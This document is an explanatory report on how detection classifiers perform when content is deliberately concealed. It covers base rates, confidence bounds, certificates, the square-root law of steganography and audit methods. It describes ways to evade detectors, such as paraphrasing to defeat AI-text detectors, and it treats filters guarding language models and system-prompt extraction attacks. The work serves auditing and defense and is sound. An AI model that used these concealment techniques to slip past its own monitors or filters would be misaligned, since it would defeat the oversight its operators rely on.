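# Detection Classifiers under Deliberate Concealment: Audits, Certificates and Their Limits

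## What a detection classifier does and what "certified" can mean

A detection classifier is a program that gives an item a score and flags the item when the score passes a threshold. The item can be an email, a student essay, a program file, a request typed into a chatbot or a computing job in a data center. Mail providers run such programs against spam, antivirus companies against malware (software written to do damage), and AI companies against requests for dangerous help. In all of these settings, someone may have a reason to hide what the program is meant to find. A spammer rewords a message or a student edits an AI-generated essay, and a detector that did well on ordinary examples may do much worse on the altered ones. Auditors therefore test detectors on deliberately altered items and measure how many get through. Researchers and testing laboratories also issue certificates for detectors,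 but they use the word "certificate" for two different things.

### From item to decision

When a teacher submits an essay to a detector of machine-written text, the detector first turns the essay into features, which are numbers that describe it. Some detectors use features chosen by their designers, typically based on the probability a language model assigns to each successive word. Others are neural networks that learned their own features from labelled examples. The detector then combines the features into a single score, say 0.62, and flags the essay if the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator, say 0.5. A flag means only that the essay's features resemble those of machine-written text, since the detector doesn't establish who wrote it.

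Features may also have little to do with what the operator cares about. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained malware detectors on Android apps, taking the harmless apps from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese app markets. One of the five features that counted most towards "harmless" was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned to tell where an app came from. When the team took the malicious apps from Google's store too, the share of malware that one detector caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, even though nobody in the experiment was trying to hide anything. The detector's accuracy, the share of all apps it classified correctly, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps in the test were harmless.

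Accuracy mixes two kinds of error, so researchers usually report them separately. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of signal-carrying items that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. The miss rate is the share of signal-carrying items that it doesn't flag, so a detector with a 95% detection rate has a 5% miss rate.

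An operator can raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold, but this also raises the false-alarm rate. Axelsson (1999) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate.

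Setting every detector to the same threshold doesn't solve the problem, because each one has its own scale. In *Who Writes What* (2025), at a threshold of 0.5, the text detector GLTR flagged 99.3% of human-written texts, while another, Binoculars, flagged practically none. On *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, some detectors flagged under 1% of real images at the default threshold and one flagged between 52% and 59%. That detector still came second in a ranking by F1 score, a common summary measure that doesn't count harmless items correctly left unflagged.

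Most careful comparisons therefore fix the false-alarm rate first. In *RAID*, a large benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tuned the threshold of each of 12 detectors so that it would wrongly flag 5% of human-written texts, then compared how much machine-written text each one caught. They could not get the false-alarm rate of ZeroGPT, a commercial product, below 16.9%.

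The right ceiling on the false alarm rate depends on the consequences of a false alarm. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), which compares methods for finding malicious circuits hidden in chip designs, bases the ceiling on the number of alarms that analysts have time to inspect. With a ceiling of 0.1%, which allowed at most 11 false alarms in a test set of 11,392 gates (the basic elements of a circuit), the better of two detectors found 55.6% of the malicious gates. With a ceiling of 0.5%, it found 69.4%. *WaveDetect* (2026) also reports detection of machine-written text at a 0.1% ceiling, on the grounds that a score averaged over all thresholds can hide poor detection at strict ones.

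### Why most flags can be wrong

When real cases are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is only 1%. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 1 item in 1,000 carries the signal. Out of 100,000 items, 100 carry the signal and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless items, which makes 999 false alarms. Of the 1,094 flags, 95 are correct, or about 9%.

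The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate (the share of all items that carry the signal), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

When b is small, the share of flags that are correct depends mainly on f. In the example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% increases that share by less than half a percentage point, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it to about 49%.

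Axelsson applied this to software that watches a computer network for intruders. He assumed a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are evidence of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every such record would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that staff would already have stopped reacting to alarms. He acknowledged that the base rates were his own assumptions, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) still found no clear understanding in the field of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

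The same arithmetic makes successful concealment hard to notice. Suppose the people behind the 100 real cases in the first example learn to hide all of them. The detector now raises 999 flags instead of 1,094, a drop of about 9%, which an operator could easily take for ordinary variation. The unflagged items also look much the same as before, since only 1 in 1,000 of them is a real case. The operator has little room to lower the threshold in response, because false alarms already take up nearly all of the analysts' time.

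### Kinds of concealment and the threat model

The concealing party is whoever alters an item so that the detector will miss the signal in it. There are four broad ways to do this, and someone planning a surprise birthday party might use all of them. Obfuscation changes the form of an item but keeps what it does or means, as when the planner writes the guest list in a language the guest of honor can't read. Masking covers the signal with other activity or noise, such as a vacuum cleaner the planner runs during a call to the caterer. Dilution spreads the signal thinly over time or over much harmless material, as when the planner buys the decorations a few at a time over two months of ordinary shopping. Mimicry gives the item the features of a harmless class, such as a calendar entry that reads "dentist" for the day of the party.

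Masking and dilution can look alike, but masking leaves the signal at full strength and covers it with something louder, as with the phone call, while dilution leaves little signal in any single event, as with the shopping trips.

How well any of this works depends on what the concealing party knows, can change and must preserve. Security researchers state their assumptions about these in a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one, often no experiment could contradict a claim that the defense works.

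The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing and may only be able to submit items and read the results, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Dugan and colleagues tested text detectors against a very weak opponent, with a single try and no knowledge of the detector. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the attacker has full knowledge, because a defender can't count on keeping a method secret. A detection rate measured against an attacker with no knowledge doesn't predict the rate against one with full knowledge. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly warns that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and that readers can't compare them directly across different ones.

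Concealing parties differ just as much in what they must preserve. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. The viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate heavy cropping or even a re-filmed television screen, so the alterations can be large and obvious as long as people can still follow the fight. Malware doesn't have to satisfy viewers, but it must still run. Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real security problems match the rule that much academic work had assumed, in which an attacker starts from a given item and may change it only slightly.

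They also consider who moves first. If the concealing party sticks to one method, the defender can collect samples and train a detector on them. But if the concealing party studies the finished detector before choosing a method, the defender has no fixed set of samples to learn from. Detection papers often neglect such questions. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate.

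The contest is also one-sided. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) gives the example of a scammer who wants a spam filter to pass a phishing email as harmless and never wants the opposite error. Ordinary senders don't change how they write, so an evaluator can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary mail, but has to measure the detection rate on messages that somebody has tried to hide. The filter also has to stop every version of the scammer's email, because the scammer needs only one to get through.

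### What a test without misses supports

Suppose that an auditor runs 59 concealed items through a detector and it flags every one. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the detector misses a share p of such items, it catches any one of them with probability 1 − p, and it catches n independent items in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

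(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This value is a confidence bound, which is a limit on an unknown rate that is computed from a finite sample and holds with a stated probability. The 95% describes the method. If auditors use it many times, the true rate will lie above the bound in at most one case in twenty. The formula gives just under 5% for 59 clean trials and just under 1% for 299, so an auditor can report "at most 5%" or "at most 1%". For ten clean trials, the bound is 26%.

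For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short series of operations without complications as proof that the procedure is safe. The same bound applies to false alarms. To support the rate of 1 in 100,000 from the network example, a tester would need to run about 300,000 harmless items without a false alarm.

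The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and each has the same chance of a miss. Both conditions can fail in an audit of concealed items. If the auditor makes 299 test texts with one paraphrasing tool, and the detector happens to work well on that tool's style, the 299 successes are closer to a single success repeated. The bound also covers only the kind of item that the auditor sampled, whereas a concealing party searches for items that the detector misses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but someone searching for one may still find it.

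### Two meanings of "certified"

The first kind of certificate, a robustness certificate, is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set can alter the classifier's decision on a given input. The set is often every change up to a certain size, and the largest size the proof covers is called the certified radius. For an image, the size might be a measure of the overall change in its pixel values. A developer with such a certificate knows that no change that small, including one nobody has thought of yet, can flip the decision on that input.

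A certificate does not show that the classifier's decision was right. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of these proofs, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier which gives the same answer for every input would be certified on all of them and still be useless. They worry that users will take "certified" as a promise of security. One reason it isn't is that an attacker can make changes too large for the certificate to cover. Re-filming a screen, as the boxing pirates did, changes almost every pixel and would probably fall far outside any radius chosen to cover slight changes.

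A product certificate is a statement by a laboratory or authority that a particular version of a product met the test criteria on the items and under the conditions of a specified test. Because the test uses a finite sample, even a perfect result supports at most a bound of the kind worked out above, and only if the laboratory chose the items in a way that fits the bound's assumptions.

A detector can have either certificate without the other. An antivirus program may pass a laboratory's test even though nobody has proved how it will behave on a single file. A research classifier may come with proofs for thousands of images that no testing laboratory has evaluated it on. NIST observes that most defenses for machine-learning systems are used because they appear to work, without proof that they do. A buyer who sees "certified" on a commercial detector is therefore probably looking at a product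 certificate, and would need to know which version the laboratory tested and whether the testers tried to hide the signal.

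## How concealment lowers a detector's score

Concealment moves the scores of signal-carrying items closer to those of harmless ones. For example, a bar manager who suspects a bartender of giving away free beer might measure how much more beer leaves the kegs each night than customers paid for. Some loss is normal, because beer spills and foams over. Suppose the normal loss follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 liter, and each night's score is its loss minus the average normal loss. Giving away d liters a night then shifts the curve to the right by d liters without changing its shape. Detectors of machine-written text or malware compute more complicated scores, but the arithmetic is similar.

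### The bell-curve model

The manager accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, so she flags any night with a score above 2.33, a value that a standard bell curve exceeds 1% of the time. If the bartender gives away 3 liters in one night, the curve centers on 3 and about 75% of it lies above the threshold. If he gives away 0.9 liters, only about 8% does. In general,

detection rate = Φ(d − 2.33),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The bartender cut the signal to less than a third, and the detection rate fell to about a tenth.

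The manager can recover much of the lost detection rate by pooling, which means adding up the scores of several windows (periods scored separately, here one night each). Over 16 nights at 0.9 liters, the free beer adds up to 14.4 liters. The random losses partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only to √16 = 4 liters. The pooled shift is 14.4 / 4 = 3.6 standard deviations, which brings the detection rate back to about 90%.

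Now suppose the bartender has only 3 liters to give away in total and spreads them over the 16 nights. The pooled shift is 3 / 4 = 0.75, and the manager detects him about 6% of the time, even though she uses all the data. If he had given away all 3 liters in a single night, she would have had a 75% chance of detecting him.

This is dilution, whereas masking raises the standard deviation. On the night of a big party, the normal loss might have a standard deviation of 3.3 liters, so 3 liters of free beer would be a shift of only 0.9 standard deviations. With a threshold set for party nights, the manager would again catch it about 8% of the time. But if the bartender makes the mess himself on a quiet night, she applies her usual threshold of 2.33 liters and flags the night about 58% of the time. Masking therefore works best when harmless items are just as noisy.

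### The square-root law

If the bartender spreads a total of S liters over n nights, the pooled shift is S / √n. To keep the manager's detection rate at 6%, he has to hold that shift at 0.75, so he can give away at most 0.75 × √n liters:

| Nights | Total free beer | Free beer per night |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 liters | 0.19 liters |
| 64 | 6 liters | 0.09 liters |
| 1,600 | 30 liters | 0.02 liters |

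To keep the pooled shift the same over a hundred times as many nights, he can give away only ten times as much beer in total. If he gives away a constant amount every night, the pooled shift keeps growing. Even at 0.1 liters a night, the shift reaches 3.6 after 1,296 nights, and the manager's detection rate reaches 90%.

The same pattern holds for steganography, the practice of hiding data inside ordinary files such as photos. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker (2006) imagined a criminal who spreads hidden data over the many pictures on his computer, and an investigator whose software estimates, with some error, how much data each picture holds. Ker assumed that hidden data shifts the estimate without changing the shape of its error, as in the bar. For a fixed risk of detection, the total amount of hidden data could then grow only with the square root of the number of pictures.

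Ker also ran experiments with a collection of 14,000 photos. Detection was possible but still poor when the hidden data took up 1% of the capacity of 10 photos, 0.3% of the capacity of 100, or 0.1% of the capacity of 1,000. These amounts equal 0.1, 0.3 and 1 times the capacity of a single photo, so a hundred times as many photos could hold ten times as much hidden data at roughly the same risk of detection. He tested only a few combinations, but the results roughly match the square-root law.

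Spreading data thinly often isn't the best tactic, because the best tactic depends on how the investigator pools the evidence. If the bartender gives away all 3 liters on one of the 16 nights and the manager looks only at the sum, her detection rate is 6%, the same as if the giveaway were spread evenly. If she tests each night separately, with a threshold strict enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, she catches the single large giveaway about 42% of the time and the evenly spread one about 2% of the time. A test that counts how many nights had above-average losses is instead weak against the single large giveaway, because one night counts the same whether 3 liters are missing or 30.

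*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a square-root law for radio. A sender transmits to a receiver while a warden listens, and the receiver and warden both hear the signal through random noise. The warden can average the power he measures over n time slots. The random error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the sender has to reduce her power per slot at the same rate to stay hidden. Her total power over n slots then grows only as √n. At such low power, the number of bits that get through is roughly proportional to the total power, so she can send on the order of √n bits. If she sends more, then as n grows either the warden becomes almost certain to detect her or the receiver can no longer decode the message reliably.

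### What the law assumes

The proof by Bash and colleagues assumes that the noise is independent across time slots and follows a bell curve. Real noise often has a shared cause. If the losses on any two nights in the bar have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the same clumsy colleague works all week, the standard deviation over 16 nights is 8 liters instead of 4. The pooled shift for 0.9 liters a night then falls from 3.6 to 1.8, and the detection rate drops from 90% to about 30%.

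The manager also has to know the average harmless loss very precisely. If a leaking tap adds an unnoticed 0.1 liters a night, her false-alarm rate over 16 nights rises from 1% to about 3%, which she may not notice. Over 1,600 nights, it rises to about 95%. Ker had this problem with his pictures. His software was almost unbiased on the main collection, but it overestimated the hidden data in some other kinds of image by 0.5% of capacity or more, and pooling turned that small error into many false alarms. An investigator cannot distinguish such a bias from a little hidden data in every picture. Retraining the software on the right kind of image solved the problem, but that requires knowing where the pictures came from.

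The law also makes assumptions about the concealing party. In his 2010 slides *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker notes that the sender and receiver need a shared secret key at least proportional in size to the message. More importantly, the law covers only imperfect hiding, which leaves some statistical difference between altered and unaltered files. If altered files have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones, nobody can detect them, and the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the available space. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) consider such perfect mimicry unlikely for complex material such as digital photos, because neither side knows the distribution of ordinary files perfectly.

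Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies. *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, by Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich (2008), extends it from batches of pictures to a single picture and reports tests with three real hiding methods. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises caution about such results, since other models of hiding allow the message to grow in proportion to n. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) points out that a highly textured picture hides data much better than a smooth one of the same size, so size alone isn't enough to determine how much data can be hidden safely. The law is more useful for judging how risk changes when a concealing party has more time or space.

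### A limit on every detector

A better score might separate free beer from spillage more clearly than the total loss does. But no score can beat a limit set by how much the distributions of harmless and signal-carrying items overlap. Statisticians measure this overlap with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to each possible item. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

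Suppose essays come in three styles and nothing else distinguishes them. Of the human-written essays, 30% are plain, 40% mixed and 30% ornate. Of the machine-written essays, 50% are plain, 40% mixed and 10% ornate. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the total variation distance, which is half their sum, is 0.2. A detector that flags every plain essay has a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The gap between the two rates is also 0.2, and no other rule gives a larger one.

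This holds in general. A detector with a fixed threshold picks out some set of items to flag, and the total variation distance is the largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate that any such set can produce. Therefore,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance.

The limit also applies to secret detectors and ones that nobody has invented yet, but even the best detector may fall well short of it at a given false-alarm rate. For two bell curves 0.9 standard deviations apart, the total variation distance is about 0.35, so the limit at a 1% false-alarm rate is 36%, while the best possible detection rate is 8%.

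Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC, a common summary of a detector's performance over all thresholds. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random signal-carrying item scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Adding up the ceiling on the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1, and capping it at 100%, gives

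AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where TV is the total variation distance. At a distance of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68.

A detector used to accuse students must meet much stricter requirements. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate require a total variation distance of at least 0.89 between human and machine text. They argue that distances this large will become rarer as language models get better at imitating human text.

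Their evidence for this premise is limited. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-word sequences, where they could compute the exact distance, and it fell as the networks grew. In another, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the estimated distance again fell with size. They call the true distance extremely hard to estimate, so they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and recorded only each word's group. This discards most of the information in a text, so the true distances could be much larger than the estimates and might not follow the same trend.

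### When more text restores detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an operator often has more than one text to go on. They give the example of a Twitter account that may belong to a person or a bot. If its posts are independent and all come from the same source, the total variation distance between human and bot collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow, provided the distance for a single post isn't zero.

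The number of texts an operator needs grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance for a single text. In the bell-curve model, a 90% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate requires about 206 texts when TV is 0.1 and about 828 when it is 0.05.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia passages. When they gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. In the bell-curve model, a second independent text raises 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something else about the experiment probably helped too. Longer texts were also easier to detect, even after a paraphrasing program had reworded them, although rewording lowered performance by about 15%. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) covers both results and also concludes that more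 samples make detection considerably easier.

The two results are mathematically consistent because both rest on the same limit. Sadasivan and colleagues apply it to one text, while Chakraborty and colleagues apply it to a collection. Which result matters depends on how many texts are available. A platform looking for bots can wait until an account has posted a thousand times, but a teacher may have only one essay. The essay's sentences share a topic and an author, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent texts. Chakraborty and colleagues account for this with a second formula, in which the required number of sentences rises with the dependence between them.

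Even with a thousand posts, pooling relies on assumptions that may fail. It assumes that a human account's posts look like random samples from all human writing, but they come from one person, who may write in an unusually plain style. Pooling then adds up the same bias with every post, and the detector becomes increasingly confident that an innocent writer is a bot. Pooling also assumes that the distance per post stays the same as the account keeps posting. A careful bot operator might mix in posts by people, or edit more heavily as the account grows. If the bell-curve shift of each post falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of posts, the pooled shift stays constant, and the platform gains nothing by waiting for more posts.

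### What concealment costs

In practice, a concealing party cannot always shrink the signal until it disappears, though the formulas might suggest otherwise, because the item still has to serve its purpose. For example, a bartender could top up the kegs with water to hide missing beer, but customers would taste it.

A concealing party can't remove some traces without giving up its purpose. The bartender can choose when to pour, but the beer he gives away has to leave the keg. The radio sender in the proof by Bash and colleagues has to emit some power for the receiver to hear anything, and if she emits too much, the warden can catch her with a simple power meter, even if he knows nothing about her code. A large computing job has to use energy, which can help reveal hidden AI training. Changing the form of the item isn't enough to hide a trace like this. Detection still isn't guaranteed, because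 the concealing party can dilute or mask the trace, and harmless activity may leave the same one.

Dilution takes time. In the table above, giving away ten times as much beer at the same risk took a hundred times as many nights. A bartender who wants the free beer for a friend's wedding next month can't use that plan. Masking can cost money, because someone has to pay for the activity that provides the cover. Perfect mimicry may take a lot of work. In one method Ker describes in his slides, the sender leaves every photo unaltered and searches for one that already happens to encode the message. For a 20-bit message, the sender would search about a million photos on average, and each additional bit doubles that number.

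Concealment may take much less effort for text. Sadasivan and colleagues had AI programs reword machine-written news passages up to five times in a row, which sharply lowered several detectors' detection rates. Five rounds with one of the programs took about 36 seconds per passage of roughly 300 tokens (words or parts of words), so a thousand passages would take about ten hours. People also rated how well the rewording preserved the content of 20 passages. With another of the programs, 92% of ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5 after one round and 80% after five. Accuracy on a separate question-answering test of the reworded texts stayed at 97%.

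How much this loss of quality matters depends on the use. According to the study, someone writing a social media post can tolerate more damage than someone writing a news article. An auditor should therefore report how much the concealment reduced quality as well as how far it lowered the detection rate. A method that defeats the detector but ruins the text is much less of a threat than one that takes 36 seconds and leaves it readable.

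### Encoded and decoded forms

A detector can also miss a signal that is still fully present but in a form the detector doesn't read. Suppose a spam filter counts suspicious words, and a spammer sends the message as a picture of text. The recipient can still read the message, but the filter finds almost no words and gives the email a low score.

The filter fails here because its designers chose features for ordinary text, or because it learned them from ordinary text. The total variation limit doesn't explain the miss. If everyone encoded their messages in the same reversible way, each message would only have a new label, so the distance between spam and ordinary mail would stay the same and an ideal detector would lose nothing. If only spammers send pictures of text, the unusual form may even be a clue that helps an ideal detector.

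The obvious remedy is to decode an item before scoring it. For example, the filter could run text recognition on every picture. An operator may also be able to inspect the item when it has to appear in decoded form. A compressed program must unpack itself before it can run, so security software can examine it then.

Decoding an input before classifying it works only if the operator knows which decoding to apply. Trying many decodings takes computing time and can produce more false alarms. If a filter tries 20 decodings, each with an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless item, it flags about 18% of harmless items. If the encoding depends on a secret key that the operator doesn't have, the data may look random to the filter. The operator could block everything that looks encrypted, but that would also block people with ordinary reasons for privacy. Ball and colleagues (2025) show in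 *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter with less computing power than the language model it guards cannot, in general, reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

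## How auditors test a classifier against concealed inputs

An audit of a detection classifier measures how often it misses items that someone has tried to hide, and how much work it takes to get one through. Suppose a bank hires an auditor to test its filter for phishing emails, which lure readers to a fake login page. The vendor reports that the filter catches 99% of these emails. The auditor has to find out whether that figure would hold against senders who are trying to get past the filter.

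### Writing down the claim

The claim "the filter stops disguised phishing" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that the filter flags at least 90% of phishing emails that a sender has reworded or turned into pictures, while flagging at most 1% of harmless mail. In the accompanying threat model, the sender might be able to submit 1,000 trial emails and see only whether each one arrives, and the final email must still bring a reader to the fake login page.

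Before testing, the auditor writes down which senders the tests will imitate and how far those senders would go to conceal their content. If the auditor does this only after the tests, a vendor whose filter failed could argue that no real sender would go to such lengths, and one whose filter passed could advertise protection against senders the tests didn't imitate. The auditor also records the filter's version and settings, since the vendor may change both soon after the tests.

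### Checking that concealed items still work

The auditor collects phishing emails and disguises them, for instance by rewording them. Some will no longer work as phishing, because the rewording dropped the link or turned a demand for a password into a harmless remark, and these shouldn't count toward the detection rate. Suppose the filter flags 60 of 100 disguised emails, but 15 of the flagged emails and 15 of the missed ones no longer work. That leaves 70 emails, of which the filter flagged 45, or 64%. An auditor who checked only the missed emails would discard 15 instead of 30 and report 60 of 85, or 71%, so it's safer to check every email before running the filter.

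Malware researchers took a while to adopt such checks. Many studies changed only the features that a detector reads, without building a program that had those changed features. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out that the altered features may not match any real malware file, even when the changes respect some of the known links between features.

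*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) expands the requirement that altered software must still work into four things every such study should specify: the changes available to the attacker, the behavior that must stay the same, what makes the result plausible to a human inspector, and the routine processing it must survive. For a phishing email, the auditor would say which parts the sender can edit and confirm that the link still works. The email would also have to look believable to a reader, and the disguise survive any clean-up the mail server performs before the filter runs.

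No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests. Pierazzi and colleagues installed their altered Android apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and started them. They call this a smoke test because it doesn't explore everything an app can do. One earlier study they review ran altered PDF malware in an isolated environment to confirm that it kept its malicious network activity. Another asked developers whether disguised source code looked human-written. For text, auditors can use human ratings and question-answering tests, as Sadasivan and colleagues did for reworded news passages.

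### Setting the threshold on harmless items

The auditor sets the threshold on harmless mail, which should include messages in the same unusual forms that phishing senders use. Suppose that, among harmless emails, the filter flags 1% of plain ones but 30% of those that consist of a picture, such as party invitations and scanned invoices. If pictures make up 5% of harmless mail, the overall false-alarm rate is about 2.5%.

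Harmless pictures also help to interpret the detection rate. The filter flags 30% of harmless pictures, so if it flags 35% of phishing emails in picture form, it is mostly detecting pictures rather than reading them. The same problem can arise with compressed files and reworded essays, and an auditor who tests only plain harmless items won't notice it.

After setting the threshold, the auditor measures the false-alarm rate on a separate collection of harmless mail and keeps the threshold fixed for the rest of the audit. Otherwise, the auditor could easily lower it whenever a test went badly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. They tested ten detectors of images subtly altered to fool an image classifier. On a collection of small photos, two of the detectors had to wrongly flag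 40% of the unaltered images to catch 70% of the altered ones.

A detector's false-alarm rate can drift even when its threshold was chosen carefully. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, set the thresholds of several network-intrusion detectors to flag 1% of harmless traffic. On harmless traffic from later in the same recordings, three of the detectors flagged 1.4% to 1.6%.

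### Running a fixed battery

The auditor then runs a fixed battery, a set of transformations chosen in advance and used the same way on every detector. It might include rewording, misspelling and conversion to pictures, each at several strengths, along with the unaltered emails for comparison. This keeps the auditor from judging the filter by its performance on undisguised phishing. It also lets the auditor compare products and check whether an update has made a filter worse.

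Zaro's battery included random changes of the same maximum size as the targeted ones. If random changes lower the detection rate just as much, the detector is fragile in general, and an attacker needs little skill to exploit it.

A vendor can train a filter on a published test battery, and a battery of weak concealment methods is easy to pass. Carlini and Wagner found that two of the detectors they tested caught nearly all images altered with two simple, widely used methods. They accept such methods as a first test but warn that most detectors that pass it fail against stronger methods.

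### Holding out whole families

A fixed battery shows how the filter handles disguises that the vendor may already have trained it on. To estimate how it would handle a new kind of disguise, the auditor uses a held-out-family test. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 phishing emails from each of five concealment families, groups of methods that work on the same principle. In a random split, 700 emails from each family go into the training data and 300 into the test. In a held-out-family split, the auditor trains the filter five times, each time leaving out one family completely and then testing on that family. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

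| Concealment family | Detection rate, random split | Detection rate, family held out |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 100% | 90% |
| Rewording | 99% | 85% |
| Padding with harmless text | 100% | 65% |
| Encoding | 98% | 40% |
| Text in pictures | 98% | 20% |
| Mean | 99% | 60% |

With the random split, the filter is trained on 700 emails from every family. Those emails may all have been made with the same few tools, so the filter may have learned only to recognize those tools. The held-out split removes that advantage.

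Zaro found a gap like this with real network traffic. With a random split and a 1% false-alarm rate, four detectors caught nearly every attack. When Zaro held out whole families of attacks, such as password guessing or botnet traffic, their mean detection rates fell to 76%, 40%, 26% and 23%. These families are kinds of attack rather than kinds of concealment, but the test works the same way. Every detector also showed a large gap on a second dataset.

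Zaro originally planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and added the held-out families only to check that the stand-ins were realistic. The stand-ins were too easy to detect to be realistic. The four detectors still caught between 91% and 99.7% of attacks under the strongest alterations that counted towards the comparison. A good result on altered versions of known attacks therefore doesn't show that a detector can handle an unfamiliar family.

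Detection rates can remain high on held-out families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks on average and raised no false alarms. The four families may have more in common than those in Zaro's data. If so, the detector could still miss a fifth family that is quite different.

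Information about the held-out family can leak into training in several ways. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), a test of detectors for attacks on websites, the held-out family isn't used to train the detectors, adjust their scores afterward or set any threshold. But if a detector is built on a pretrained language model, the family may have been in that model's original training data, which the provider doesn't fully document. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) also holds out harmless records from the computers that produced the held-out attacks, which keeps the detector from simply recognizing the computer. Reporting a separate rate for each family isn't enough if the detector trained on all of them, and *NeuroTrace* (2026) explicitly declines to call such a test evidence about unseen attacks.

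Whole collections of data can cause the same problem as families. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious requests to language models on 18 collections of prompts. One detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on an ordinary random split, but only 0.912 when Fomin held out each collection in turn. Many of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well by recognizing which collection a prompt came from. Another classifier identified the collection 96.6% of the time.

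If the bank's auditor has only the finished filter and cannot retrain it, the auditor can build a new family and keep it secret from the vendor until the test. This is a weaker test than a full set of held-out splits, because it covers one new family instead of five.

### Adaptive tests and levels of access

Real senders can react to the filter, so the auditor also runs an adaptive test, choosing inputs in response to this detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense. If the vendor changes the filter afterwards, the auditor has to adapt the attack to the new version. The auditor also states a budget, such as 1,000 queries per email and 40 hours of work, because readers can conclude little from a failed attack without knowing how much effort went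 into it.

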